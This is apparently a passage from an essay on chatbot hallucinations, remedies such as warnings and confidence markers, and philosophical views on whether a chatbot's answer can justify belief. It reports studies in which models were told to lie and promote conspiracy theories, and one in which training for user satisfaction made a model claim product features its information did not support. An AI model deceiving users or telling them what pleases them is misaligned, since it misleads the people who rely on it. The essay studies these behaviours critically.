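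Because every participant received false information, the experiment can't show how a chatty style affects belief in true answers. It may raise belief in true and false answers alike, in which case people would be no worse at telling them apart but would accept more of a friendlier chatbot's errors.

A chatbot can also argue for a falsehood at length. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers instructed the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. Across four experiments, they found no consistent advantage for the truth. The models could substantially raise or lower average belief in a conspiracy theory, although large changes of mind were more common when the model argued against it.

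Participants whose chatbot had promoted the conspiracy theory rated it as more informative and more collaborative than other participants rated theirs, and reported more trust in AI. A user's satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that an answer is accurate. But these models had instructions to mislead, which chatbots normally don't have. The models became much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories when the researchers told them to give only accurate information. GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them in the first place.

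### Medical advice in conversation

A trial led by University of Oxford researchers, published in Nature Medicine by Andrew Bean and colleagues, tested what members of the public gain from asking chatbots about their health. *Почему ИИ не подскажет вам правильный диагноз, хотя знает больше врачей* (2026), a Russian news article about the trial on Hi-News.ru, reports that chatbots now do better than most doctors on medical exams, but that people who used them to work out what their symptoms meant did no better than people without AI. Bean and colleagues report that chatbot users identified a relevant condition at most 34.5% of the time, compared with about 47% for the control group, and were no better at choosing the right level of care. The news article attributes the problem to how people talk to the chatbots, rather than to what the models know.

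A patient has to decide which facts to mention, whereas an exam question already contains the facts needed to answer it. Someone might ask about a bad headache but leave out a stiff neck because it seems unrelated. The chatbot may then give a reasonable answer about headaches and miss a medical emergency. Or it may list four possible causes, including the right one, and the user may pick another because it sounds more familiar. The chatbot doesn't have to say anything false in either case, so a user who could spot every hallucination would still come away with the wrong idea.

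This weakens the link between a chatbot's test scores and its usefulness. Accuracy on complete, clearly written questions shows how well a model can answer when someone else has already worked out what to include and how to phrase it. But newer models may be better at asking for missing facts.

Clive Flashman of the organisation Patient Safety Learning argues in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation* (2026) that people need to learn how to use commercial AI tools for health questions. Training could help a patient remember to mention a stiff neck, but only up to a point, since a patient who knew which symptoms mattered would need advice less. Doctors deal with this problem by asking questions, and developers can train chatbots to do the same.

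### Warnings and stated confidence

The simplest remedy is a general warning that answers may be wrong. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) tested such a warning on 419 people, using GPT-3.5 answers with different degrees of hallucination. The warning lowered belief in the false answers without significantly lowering belief in the true ones. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and errors in newer models' answers may be harder to spot.

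A general warning doesn't identify which answers are false, so it probably has this effect by making people compare answers more carefully with what they already know. If so, it should help most with subjects they know something about, and hardly at all with those they don't, such as the dose of an unfamiliar drug.

Liao and Sundar got a less encouraging result from a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. McVerry reports that the icon alone didn't reduce trust. The two experiments used different warnings and answers, so they don't contradict each other. But users can easily stop noticing an icon that appears beside every answer.

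A more informative remedy is to mark individual answers with the chatbot's confidence. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, many participants saw high or low confidence expressed as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%), or a sentence in the answer itself, such as a remark that few sources gave the same instructions. The researchers attached both levels of confidence to correct and wrong answers alike.

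Participants rated the accuracy of answers marked as low confidence at 3.62 on average, and those marked as high confidence at 3.77. This drop of 0.15 points was about as large as the effect of an answer being wrong. It was also about the same for correct and wrong answers, so the markings lowered belief in true answers too.

The confidence markings in this experiment bore no relation to the truth, so they couldn't have helped anyone. They might help in a real product if the chatbot marks its wrong answers as uncertain more often than its right ones, as in the example of the 100 answers. The same reaction from readers would then remove more false beliefs than true ones. The benefit depends on how well the chatbot's stated confidence tracks its accuracy and on how strongly readers respond. With a drop of only 0.15 on a five-point scale, readers were far from ignoring the hedged answers.

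A confidence marking could do more good by prompting people to check. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people, one of whom said that it would show "how much research I should put in myself". But another took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Others thought a percentage gave the chance that the answer was right, the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. Some switched between meanings during the interview. A reader who takes "85% confident" to mean that the answer has already been checked will check less than one who expects 15% of such answers to be wrong.

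Expressing confidence in words is no clearer than expressing it in numbers. People differ widely in what they take phrases like "very confident" to mean, according to Warren and colleagues, whose evidence includes a 2025 paper by Steyvers and colleagues, *What large language models know and what people think they know*. A chatbot's wording could therefore match its accuracy and still give many readers the wrong idea of how sure to be.

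Another option is to highlight the doubtful parts of an answer. According to Warren and colleagues, an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson found that this reduced people's reliance on wrong answers but also made them more likely to reject correct ones. Do and colleagues found that highlighting phrases according to how factual they were made answers easier to check and increased trust. The results may differ because highlighting can encourage readers either to look up a doubtful sentence or to assume it is false, which leads them to reject some true ones.

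### Source links and conflicting answers

Sunnie Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that people who checked the sources a chatbot linked to became better at judging when they could rely on its answers, although they still relied on some wrong ones. But the same researchers found that just showing sources made people more confident in the answers they gave, and seemed to make the chatbot more credible, as Warren and colleagues report.

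One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees said that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research", but had also come across links to websites that didn't exist. In the experiment, source icons appeared under both correct and wrong answers, and participants who saw only the icons gave the highest average accuracy rating, 3.79. The differences between the types of indicator were too small to rule out chance, but there was no sign that the icons made anyone more sceptical.

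Links often fail to support the answers they accompany, as Oumi found with Google's AI Overviews. A reader who takes the presence of a link as proof will not notice this.

Design can make people more likely to look at the evidence for a claim. Warren and colleagues cite findings that people often ignore clickable links but pay more attention to evidence that opens within the page. Their interviewees preferred short extracts that showed which passage supported which claim, because these took less effort to check. Users still have to open the source to be sure that an extract is genuine.

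Conflicting answers can reveal an error without any outside source, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai. But people see the conflict only if they ask more than once, and in a survey by Warren and colleagues, comparing answers from several chatbots was one of the least common ways of checking.

A person who ignored every answer that changed on a second try would also discard some correct ones. In Kalai and colleagues' test of Gemini 3 Pro, abstaining when two answers differed removed about one correct answer for every two errors. That trade is worthwhile when an error could cause serious harm, as with a drug dose, but not in a pub quiz. The method also misses any error that the model repeats.

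The table shows how each remedy affected belief in false and true answers. The experiments measured different things, including perceived accuracy, trust and reliance, so their effect sizes aren't comparable.

| Remedy | Source | False answers | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | Nahar and colleagues | Belief fell | No significant change |
| Small warning icon | McVerry | No reduction in trust from the icon alone | Not tested |
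| Low-confidence marking | Warren and colleagues | Belief fell slightly | Belief fell by about as much |
| Highlighting of uncertain parts | Bo, Wan and Anderson | Reliance fell | Rejection rose |
| Source icons, unopened | Warren and colleagues | No sign of a fall | No sign of a fall |
| Button for checking the answer | McVerry | Trust fell among those who clicked | Not tested |

The result for the button needs some caution. Liao and Sundar required some participants to click it and let others choose. Those who chose to click may have been more suspicious before they saw the evidence, which may explain some of the difference between them and the people who didn't click. Requiring everyone to click avoids this problem, but a product that made people check every answer would lose much of the convenience that attracts them to chatbots.

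### How often people check

Most users say they check chatbots' answers at least sometimes. In May 2025, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Only 39 said they never checked a chatbot's answers, and only 14 said they always did. The rest, almost 95%, said they checked some of the time. They most often looked for more information online, reviewed the chatbot's sources or read what other people had written on the subject.

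The survey doesn't show what share of answers people check, because "some of the time" could mean half of them or one in fifty. On average, respondents were close to neutral on whether they assume answers are accurate until proven otherwise and on whether they check only what seems obviously false. Someone who checks only what seems obviously false would have had little reason to check the wrong dose of labetalol.

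Liao and Sundar's experiment recorded what people did instead of asking them. When participants had an optional button for checking the answer, nearly half clicked it. People probably check less often in everyday use, since these participants had the button right in front of them and had agreed to help test the product. Even in the experiment, about half of the people who had just received false health information did not check it.

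Defenders of chatbots can point out that people don't need to check everything. A reasonable person checks when a mistake would have serious consequences, and the survey offers some support for this. When asked why they check, 39% of respondents mentioned important or high-stakes subjects, and 52% said they wanted to be sure before passing the information on. About 79% said it would be important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health or medical advice, compared with 42% for role-playing and games.

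But people don't always check answers, even when the stakes are high. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* had their case and their reputations to lose, and they still filed invented decisions. Charlotin's database contains many more such filings, although it can't show how many people found and removed false citations before filing. Lack of time is one obstacle. An interviewee told Warren and colleagues that she probably wouldn't check a source if she were in a rush, as people with urgent problems often are.

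### What knowledge and experience add

Knowing the subject helps users a great deal in spotting wrong answers. In April 2026, Sam Illingworth asked Claude to summarise a research paper he had co-written, and it answered that the paper had proved poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper was a study of poems about environmental change by two community groups, and it didn't examine memory. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes the summary as well written and confident, and says the precise figure made it seem checked. He caught the error only because the paper was his own.

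A programmer who asks about a familiar language has the same advantage, as does a gardener who asks about a plant they have grown for years. This makes chatbots safer for saving time on work that people could do themselves. But people also ask chatbots about things they don't know, and then they lose this advantage. Spotting errors in their own field could even mislead people into thinking they would notice errors elsewhere. In Warren and colleagues' survey, 45% of respondents were quite or extremely confident that they could judge the accuracy of a chatbot's answers.

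Finding errors can correct users' excessive trust in a chatbot. About 81% of the survey's respondents had noticed at least one false or inaccurate answer in the previous 30 days. In the experiment, participants who had seen a confidence indication lowered their trust by an average of 1.4 points out of 5 when they learned that the answer was wrong, and raised it by less than half a point when they learned that it was right. Trust fell more when the chatbot had expressed high confidence in the wrong answer.

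Users can learn only from the errors they discover. Suppose a person asks 50 questions, gets 5 wrong answers and notices one of them. Based on their own experience, they would think the chatbot is wrong 2% of the time, when the true rate is 10%. Someone whose snake plant dies after a chatbot advised watering it daily may blame the pot and never discover that the advice was wrong.

Surveys about harm have the same weakness. *Ask ChatGPT* (Wang and Kantarcioglu, 2025) cites one in which 70% of users called ChatGPT helpful and 10% said that following its guidance had harmed them. The 10% includes only people who traced the harm back to the chatbot. The survey also shows that most users find chatbots worth using, but they could do so while missing a fair number of errors if most of the answers are right.

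False beliefs needn't be permanent. Costello and colleagues found that later corrections reversed the effect of chatbots that had promoted a conspiracy theory. Those chatbots also had little effect on the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while chatbots that argued against conspiracy theories improved the posts considerably. This is somewhat reassuring about famous falsehoods, which many people are ready to correct, but nobody is likely to correct a wrong date in one person's private conversation.

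Illingworth now asks for the original source of every answer, which takes about two minutes per answer. Doing this for the 100 answers in the example at the start would take more than three hours, which helps explain why most people check only some. Checking just the 15 hedged answers would take half an hour and cut the number of false beliefs from 10 to 4. Without the hedges, a reader who knew nothing about the subject could check 15 random answers in the same time and expect to catch only one or two errors.

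## Whether a chatbot's word can justify a belief

Suppose a woman who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen. The chatbot correctly answers that the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding, and she believes it without checking. Premise 4 implies that her belief is unjustified even though it is true, because it came from a source that is often wrong in ways users can't see.

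Some philosophers argue that a chatbot has no regard for truth, so even its correct answers are suspect. Others ask whether a chatbot can tell people things the way a doctor can, or is more like a measuring instrument.

### The argument from indifference to truth

In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater use "bullshit" in a technical sense from Harry Frankfurt's 1986 essay *On Bullshit*. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, but Frankfurt's bullshitter doesn't care what the truth is. For example, a student who hasn't read the book but wants to sound informed may say true and false things without paying attention to which are which. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt adds that bullshitters needn't deceive anyone about the facts, but always try to deceive people about what they are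 up to, as the student does by pretending to report what the book says.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater consider this last condition too strict. One of Frankfurt's own examples is Fania Pascal, who told Ludwig Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had been run over. She was surely not trying to deceive him about how much she knew about dogs. They therefore count any utterance as bullshit if the speaker is indifferent to its truth. They call it "hard" bullshit if the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda, and "soft" bullshit otherwise.

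Their argument that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit has four steps.

1. An utterance is bullshit if its producer is indifferent to whether it is true.
2. If ChatGPT has no intentions, it doesn't intend to convey truths, so it is indifferent.
3. If ChatGPT does have intentions, they follow its design, which is to produce text that reads like a person's. It then aims to be convincing rather than accurate, so it is still indifferent.
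4. Either way, what ChatGPT produces is bullshit.

None of these steps depends on an answer being false, so the argument applies to true answers too. Human bullshitters are also often right, since true statements tend to be convincing. On this view, a chatbot is doing the same thing when it gives the correct answer about warfarin as when it invents a court case.

Neither ChatGPT nor a rock intends to convey truths, but Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that only ChatGPT can be called a bullshitter, because it produces meaningful sentences that look like statements of fact and its makers designed it to make them convincing.

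They are more cautious about hard bullshit. ChatGPT's function is to imitate a human speaker, and if a function can count as an intention, ChatGPT intends to pass for something with beliefs and goals of its own. They acknowledge that this depends on controversial views about the mind.

### From indifference to unreliability

A machine can be accurate without caring about truth. For example, people reasonably believe what a thermometer shows. The liquid in it expands as the room warms, so the reading depends on the temperature. Indifference to truth is a warning sign in people, though, because they usually get things right by trying to. If a student isn't trying to report what a book says, little else keeps the essay accurate.

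Hicks, Humphries and Slater could answer that a thermometer's maker designed it to follow the temperature, whereas a language model follows other text, but that text also depends on the world. Doctors saw patients bleed, researchers wrote about it, many websites repeated the warning, and training on those pages made the warning a probable answer. *ChatGPT is not bullshit* (Routledge, 2025) compares this to a compass, which helps people find geographic north by responding to the Earth's magnetic field. After "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and", the most probable next word also makes the sentence true.

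The compass is a good comparison partly because compasses have errors too. The needle points to magnetic north, which differs from true north by an amount that varies by location, and navigators use a chart to correct for this. A chatbot's accuracy also varies, from high for facts that many pages repeat to low for a birthday that appears on one page, but users have no chart to correct for its errors.

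Routledge also objects that Frankfurt's concept is a moral one. Frankfurt's bullshitter has an ulterior motive, while an actor rehearsing a play is indifferent to the truth of the lines without bullshitting anyone. This is a good objection to calling chatbot output bullshit. It is a weaker objection to the worry about trusting a source that is indifferent to truth, because a theatre audience knows that the lines aren't reports, whereas the patient asked the chatbot for a fact.

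Step 3 depends on what ChatGPT is for. In a longer reply, *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (2025), Routledge draws on several philosophical accounts of function, including Larry Wright's. Roughly, Wright holds that a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there, as pumping blood explains why animals have hearts. On that account, if developers keep the versions of a model that answer more questions correctly, giving correct answers is part of what the model is for. But Kalai and colleagues found that most benchmarks also reward guessing, so developers are partly selecting for bullshit in Frankfurt's sense.

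Hicks, Humphries and Slater also thought their account made better predictions than the hallucination account. If a chatbot hallucinates, connecting it to real sources should help. If it is only trying to sound convincing, they argued, it will use the sources to sound more convincing. In 2024 they could point to disappointing attempts to connect chatbots to databases and search engines. In later results, search seems to help considerably with short factual questions. However, the pages linked from Google's AI Overviews often didn't fully support even the correct answers, so the worry that chatbots would use sources just to sound convincing had some basis.

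The argument therefore doesn't show that chatbots are unreliable, and its authors accept that a bullshitter can be more accurate than chance. But it gives a reason for caution when the usual connection between text and fact fails. A person who cares about the truth may notice that something is wrong and stop, whereas a chatbot may keep answering, like a broken thermometer that always shows 20 degrees.

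### Fisher's test of whether anything checked the answer

Fisher (2024) raises a different problem for the argument in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*. A speaker can be indifferent to the truth of what they say only if they are saying something, and on the usual philosophical view this takes intentions. Wind in the trees can sound like "shhh" without telling anyone to be quiet. If ChatGPT has no mind, it may not be saying anything, and so may not be a bullshitter.

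Fisher avoids the problem by asking about procedures instead of attitudes. In this account, a model engages in "mindless bullshitting" when it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true. In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time the former British prime minister John Major fell into a pond. Fisher knew of no such incident, but ChatGPT placed it in the summer of 1992 and added that Major had emerged with a good-natured smile. In November, it answered the same question by saying there was no record of the event. Fisher at first took this as a sign that ChatGPT had begun to check its answers, but notes that other users could still get false accounts.

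A model stops bullshitting, in Fisher's sense, if it compares a draft answer with reference texts, retrieves the answer from a document or passes a calculation to suitable software. Fisher allows that a model might consult poor sources and give false answers without bullshitting, just as a person can sincerely repeat something from an unreliable book.

A chatbot can therefore bullshit in Fisher's sense and still be reliable, or be unreliable without bullshitting. A model is bullshitting if it correctly names the capital of France without checking, but not if it reports what it found on a crank's website. The warfarin patient would gain little from learning that the chatbot had consulted a source unless she also knew that the source was good.

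### Measurements of disregard for truth

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, try to measure indifference. They compare what a model asserts with what it "believes", which they estimate from the probabilities it gives to the possible answers to a multiple-choice question. Their Bullshit Index is

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to a statement, $y$ is 1 if it asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it, and $r$ is the correlation between the two. Suppose a model gives a probability of 90% to 50 statements and 10% to another 50. If it asserts the first 50 and denies the rest, the correlation is 1 and the index is 0. If it does the reverse, the correlation is −1 and the index is again 0, because a consistent liar's claims also depend on what the liar believes. If it asserts half of each group, the correlation is 0 and the index is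 1.

They used the index to study training on human preferences. In a simulated shop, a user asked an AI assistant about a feature of a product. The assistant's information showed that the product had the feature, showed that it didn't, or didn't settle the question. The user could see only the price. The table shows how often Llama-3-8b, a small model from Meta, claimed that the product had the feature.

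| The assistant's information | Before training for user satisfaction | After |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three situations were equally common, so the model's information supported about 73% of its positive claims before the training and 39% afterwards. The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285, and users were more satisfied. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the facts, rather than much more confused about them.

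This is the best evidence that indifference can make a model unreliable, but it also counts against the claim that indifference is built into every language model, because the same model's claims depended much more on its information before the training than after it. *The Polite Liar* (2025) makes the broader claim that the signals used in training on human preferences, such as fluency and helpfulness, don't encode truth at all. That is nearly true of the simulated shop, where users couldn't see whether the product had the feature they wanted. It is less true when raters check the answers, or when developers train a model on problems with known solutions.

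Models also differ widely in how they handle questions that make no sense. Arena, a site that compares AI models, describes BullshitBench v2, a test of 100 questions that combine real technical terms in meaningless ways. Across 88 model configurations, the share of answers that clearly rejected the question ranged from 2% for GPT-4o-mini to 91% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI's best result was 48%. Extra reasoning didn't reliably help, and it made some models worse, possibly because developers train reasoning models to solve whatever problem they receive. All of these systems generate text one token at a time, so that method alone can't explain the differences.

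An independent critique, *BullshitBench v2*, argues that the test rewards flat refusal, so its scores reflect answering style as well as the ability to spot nonsense. A model that points out the nonsense and then tries to help may score lower than one that only points it out. This makes the ranking less certain, but a model that treats nearly all the questions as sensible clearly has a problem.

Instructions also affect whether a chatbot's answers are true. *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested three models under instructions to tell the truth, lie or bullshit. When told to tell the truth, the models chose the correct answer at least 99.9% of the time and generally generated the least reasoning. The questions were evidently easy for them, so this result is little evidence of their accuracy on other questions. But a system whose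 text had no connection with truth couldn't have followed the instruction to tell the truth so well.

Studies of "bullshit" measure different things. *The BS-Meter* (2024) compares the language of 1,000 scientific papers with pseudo-scientific text generated by ChatGPT. The resulting statistical model detects features of style, so it could miss a wrong drug dose in a plainly worded sentence.

### Whether people need reasons to believe what others tell them

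Most people who know that warfarin and ibuprofen are dangerous to take together learned it from a doctor, a pharmacist or a leaflet. Philosophers call this learning from testimony, using "testimony" for anything one party tells another, not just evidence in court. They disagree about what makes it reasonable to believe testimony.

One tradition, reductionism, goes back to David Hume, who held that we believe reports because experience has shown that reports of that kind usually turn out to be true. This view reduces the authority of testimony to that of other evidence, such as observation and memory, so a hearer needs reasons that don't depend on the speaker's word. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* lists several objections to this requirement. One is that nobody has personally checked enough reports to support all the trust they place in other people.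 Another is that young children learn from their parents long before they could assemble a case for believing them.

The rival tradition goes back to Thomas Reid, who compared testimony to perception. People don't have to prove that their eyes work before they believe there is a table in front of them. On this view, they may also believe what they are told without first proving that the speaker is reliable, unless they have a reason not to, such as a sign that the speaker is joking or has something to gain. In 1993, Tyler Burge argued that an intelligible statement normally comes from a rational source, and that a rational source is normally a guide to the truth.

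A chatbot user can in some ways meet Hume's standard more easily than someone who asks a stranger for directions. Anyone can ask a chatbot a hundred questions with known answers in an afternoon, and researchers publish tests of many products. The warfarin patient could have good evidence if she had seen the chatbot's test results for common drug combinations, but much weaker evidence if she had only found it helpful with recipes and emails, especially since users miss many of the errors they encounter.

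Reid's default applies less clearly to chatbots. Reid thought that people naturally tend to tell the truth, and that this matches their natural tendency to believe others. A language model has no such tendency of its own, although it learned from the writing of people who did. Burge's argument has a similar gap. A fluent, relevant sentence used to be excellent evidence of a person who understood the subject, but chatbots can now produce such sentences too.

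Even if the default applies, learning about a chatbot's failures may provide a reason to set it aside, which philosophers call a defeater. The fact that chatbots make mistakes can't be enough, because doctors do too, and a patient who dismissed every fallible source would have none left. Evidence that the chatbot often gets drug questions wrong would be enough. Invented court cases fall somewhere in between. They are evidence that a chatbot may make something up when it lacks information, but it is less likely to lack information about a famous drug interaction.

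### Whether a chatbot can testify

Some philosophers think a speaker gives the hearer more than evidence. On the assurance view, a person who tells someone something gives their word and takes responsibility for its truth. If a friend says "The 9:15 still runs on Sundays, I promise" and the train doesn't run, the friend owes an apology and perhaps a lift. A chatbot can generate the same sentence, but it can't feel ashamed, lose a friend or give the hearer a lift if the sentence is false.

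*Chatbot apologies* (2025) connects this with the charge of bullshit, which it says fits well with the view that chatbots can't make genuine assertions. It also notes that Frankfurt's concept of bullshit doesn't fit apologies, because people don't expect an apology to track the truth the way an assertion should. In ChatGPT's apology about Saturn's density, the empty regret did no harm, but the false correction could have misled the user.

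Philosophers draw a related distinction between trust and reliance. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier mentions Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If Kant had slept in, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have betrayed them, because he had never committed to telling them the time. They relied on him without trusting him in the full sense. If trust requires someone who can honour or betray it, people can only rely on a chatbot, although they may still trust the company behind it.

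None of this settles whether the patient's belief is justified. Kant's neighbours could reasonably believe that it was half past three when he walked past, even though he wasn't telling them the time. If a chatbot can't testify, its answers may still be evidence in the way a clock's reading is. But Reid's default trust covers only what speakers tell us, so the patient would then need some indication that this particular chatbot is reliable.

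### Lackey's consistent liar

Jennifer Lackey's book *Learning from Words* (2008) challenges the idea that a hearer can gain knowledge from a speaker only if the speaker has it. In one of her imaginary cases, a brain lesion has given a woman called Bertha consistent patterns of false perceptual belief, so that she nearly always takes a deer for a horse. She is also a compulsive liar, with equally consistent patterns, and when she believes she has seen a horse she nearly always reports a deer. The two faults cancel out, so her reports of animals are highly reliable. Her neighbours consider her trustworthy, and only the surgeon who caused this pattern knows about it. Lackey holds that when Bertha tells a man called Henry that there is a deer on a nearby trail, he can come to know this, even though Bertha does not believe it herself.

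In a less fanciful case, a teacher believes in creationism but teaches evolution accurately because she thinks it is her duty to teach what the evidence supports. Her pupils learn about evolution from her even though she doesn't believe in it. Lackey concludes that people learn from one another's words rather than beliefs.

Zimmerman (2008), who reviewed Lackey's book, agrees that people can gain knowledge from speakers who don't believe what they say, provided that the testimony is reliable, safe and sensitive. Roughly, testimony is safe if it could not easily have been wrong, and sensitive if the speaker would not have given it had it been false. Philosophy Now's *Learning from Words*, another review, objects that Lackey's account separates being a reliable believer from being a reliable testifier. This separation is strange for people, who normally say what they think, but it may be unavoidable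 for chatbots if they have no beliefs.

If Henry can learn from Bertha, the chatbot's lack of sincere belief in its answer about warfarin doesn't by itself prevent the patient from learning from it. It also doesn't matter much whether Hicks, Humphries and Slater are right that chatbots are indifferent to the truth, since Bertha is trying to deceive, which is worse than indifference.

But the case doesn't show that chatbots are reliable. Lackey stipulates that Bertha's errors and lies cancel out, whereas for a chatbot someone has to measure how often the answers are right. Bertha is also reliable only about a limited range of things, so a visitor who asked her about mushrooms might be in danger. Her reliability also depends on a precise arrangement in her brain. If a second operation changed it, her neighbours would go on believing her, much as users go on believing a chatbot after its developer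 replaces the model.

Lackey doesn't think reliability is enough either. According to SlugBooks's description of the book, she holds that a hearer also needs positive reasons, even though testimony is a source of knowledge in its own right. Henry has such reasons because he knows that Bertha has a good reputation and that deer are common on such trails. The patient would likewise need some reason to think that chatbots get questions like hers right.

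Fricker's *Unreliable Testimony* describes the leading objection to reliabilism. Many philosophers think that knowledge requires the believer to be rational or responsible, which a reliable process can't guarantee. Someone who believed every reading on an unfamiliar dial that happened to be accurate would have true beliefs from a reliable source, but it would be odd to call that person reasonable.

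### The chatbot as an instrument

Scientists often use computer simulations that nobody can follow step by step. In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argue that such a simulation can still justify belief, as long as there are good grounds for thinking it reliable. They call this position computational reliabilism. The grounds include tests that the program solves its equations correctly, comparisons of its results with the world, and checks that a result holds under small changes in the model's assumptions. Expert knowledge and the past successes and failures of similar methods also count.

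A chatbot is opaque in the same way, and published tests can be grounds for thinking it reliable. But a weather simulation answers one kind of question, while a chatbot will attempt almost any, so good results on history questions do little to support an answer about bleeding.

Ramón Alvarado objects that rigorous uses of a model require knowledge of how and why it fails, and that nobody can generally trace an error in a neural network, the kind of program behind a chatbot, to a particular step in the computation. Rathkopf agrees that such errors generally can't be traced, but thinks the reliability that matters is that of the whole workflow, which includes the model and all the checks around it. Scientists draw conclusions from this workflow rather than directly from a generative model, and the workflow can be reliable even if the model still hallucinates. To make it reliable, people need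 to know when errors occur and enough about the subject to catch them, but they don't need to trace each error to its cause.

The main example is AlphaFold 3, which sometimes predicts a compact shape for a stretch of protein that has no fixed shape. Its developers dealt with the problem in several stages.

- They added to the training data predictions from an older model that draws such stretches as long, loose loops. This greatly reduced the hallucinations but didn't eliminate them.
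- AlphaFold 3 generates many candidate structures for each protein, and a separate procedure ranks them. The ranking uses a part of the network that the developers trained to predict errors instead of structures.
- The ranking also uses knowledge of chemistry. It penalises structures in which too many atoms overlap, and it favours those that leave more of the protein exposed to its surroundings, as shapeless stretches usually are.
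- The user receives the best candidate with a confidence score for each part, so a chemist can rely on one region and disregard another.

The developers tested the ranking and the scores on data they hadn't used to train the model. Without such tests, a confidence score could be as unreliable as the model's other outputs.

Rathkopf's other example, a weather model called SEEDS, typically generates 512 forecasts for the same date. The researchers can't rule out that some may be physically impossible. But each forecast contributes very little to the overall estimate, so a few bad ones do little harm unless many share the same fault. The researchers also compared the resulting probabilities with weather records they had set aside for the purpose.

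Both workflows depend on established knowledge, one of proteins and the other of the atmosphere. Rathkopf concludes that without such knowledge, it may be impossible to build a reliable workflow around a generative model.

### Whether an ordinary user has a workflow

Common drug interactions are well established, and pharmacists have kept reference lists of them for decades, so a company could build a workflow much like AlphaFold's. The chatbot would turn "my blood thinner and the stuff for my knee" into two drug names, and ordinary software would look up the pair. Or the software could check the chatbot's draft answers before the user saw them.

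Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 questions about drug interactions and gets 100 wrong. A check blocks 90 of the wrong answers, but also mistakenly blocks 45 of the 900 right ones. Users then see 865 answers, of which 855 are right. The model has not improved, but the error rate among the answers users see has fallen from 10% to about 1.2%. The 135 users whose answers were blocked have to look elsewhere.

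A person using a general chatbot has only loose substitutes. They can ask twice, look for hedges, open the links or compare the answer with what they already know. Each of these can catch errors, but no one has tested them as a set on the user's kind of question, the way AlphaFold's developers tested their scores. The warfarin patient didn't use any of them. Rathkopf's scientists are effective because they can compare an answer with their own knowledge of the subject. She couldn't do that, because she was asking about a subject she didn't know.

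She might still be using a workflow without knowing it. If the company had built in a good check, her belief would come from a reliable process even if she had never heard of it. Rathkopf accepts the consequence that a person can gain knowledge through a reliable workflow without knowing that it is reliable. Similarly, most people who learn the temperature from a thermometer have never seen anyone calibrate one.

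### Where the views part over the warfarin answer

The table applies each view to the patient's belief. The verdicts are inferences, since none of these philosophers discusses her case.

| View | Is her belief justified? | What known chatbot failures do to it |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference argument | No, if a source has to care about truth | Little, because correct answers are just as suspect |
| Reductionism | Only if she has good evidence about answers of this kind | They weaken her evidence if they concern similar questions |
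| Default trust | Yes, if the default covers chatbots and she has no reason for doubt | They can cancel the default once she learns of them |
| Lackey's view | Only if such answers are reliable and she has positive reasons | They can undermine either condition |
| Process reliabilism | Yes, if the chatbot is usually right about such questions | Nothing, unless they show a high error rate for such questions |
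| Workflow view | Yes, if the product has effective checks | They show its builders which checks it needs |

The sharpest disagreement is over whether a user needs good evidence that a chatbot is reliable before its word can justify her belief. Suppose the chatbot gets common drug combinations right 99% of the time, but she has never seen a test and believes it only because it writes well. A process reliabilist can call her belief justified, but a reductionist can't, because she has no good evidence of the chatbot's reliability. Now suppose the chatbot is right only 60% of the time, but she has read a careful, mistaken report that puts the figure at 99%. A reductionist can call her reasonable because she has good evidence, but a process reliabilist can't call her belief justified, because it comes from an unreliable process.

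Now suppose she has read about the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* and believes the warfarin answer anyway. The case gives her a strong reason to doubt any legal citation from a chatbot, but a weaker reason to doubt a warning that appears on many medical websites. Reliabilists and reductionists would both want to know how accurately chatbots answer drug questions. Goldman's version of reliabilism adds that a belief isn't justified if another reliable process available to the believer would have led them to give it up. Reading the leaflet in the warfarin box was another reliable process available to her, but it would have confirmed her belief, so this condition doesn't count against her.

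If the chatbot had wrongly told her that the combination was safe, reading the leaflet would have changed her mind. Goldman's condition would then make her belief unjustified, even if the chatbot was right about 99% of such questions. Yet in both cases she would have asked the same question and left the leaflet unread. Philosophers who tie justification to responsible conduct would therefore treat the two beliefs alike, and would object to both if she had good reason to open the leaflet first.

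All of these views except the indifference argument allow that a chatbot that is often wrong overall could still justify a belief about some narrower subject. Premise 4 is therefore too strong if it covers every answer from a source with a high average error rate. It is much more plausible if it covers only users who can't tell whether the chatbot does well on the subject of their question. The warfarin patient is a borderline case, because the interaction is well known but she may have no way of knowing this. If she had asked about a new drug and a herbal remedy, the chatbot might have answered just as fluently with only one page to draw on, or none.

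## What developers, deployers and users owe

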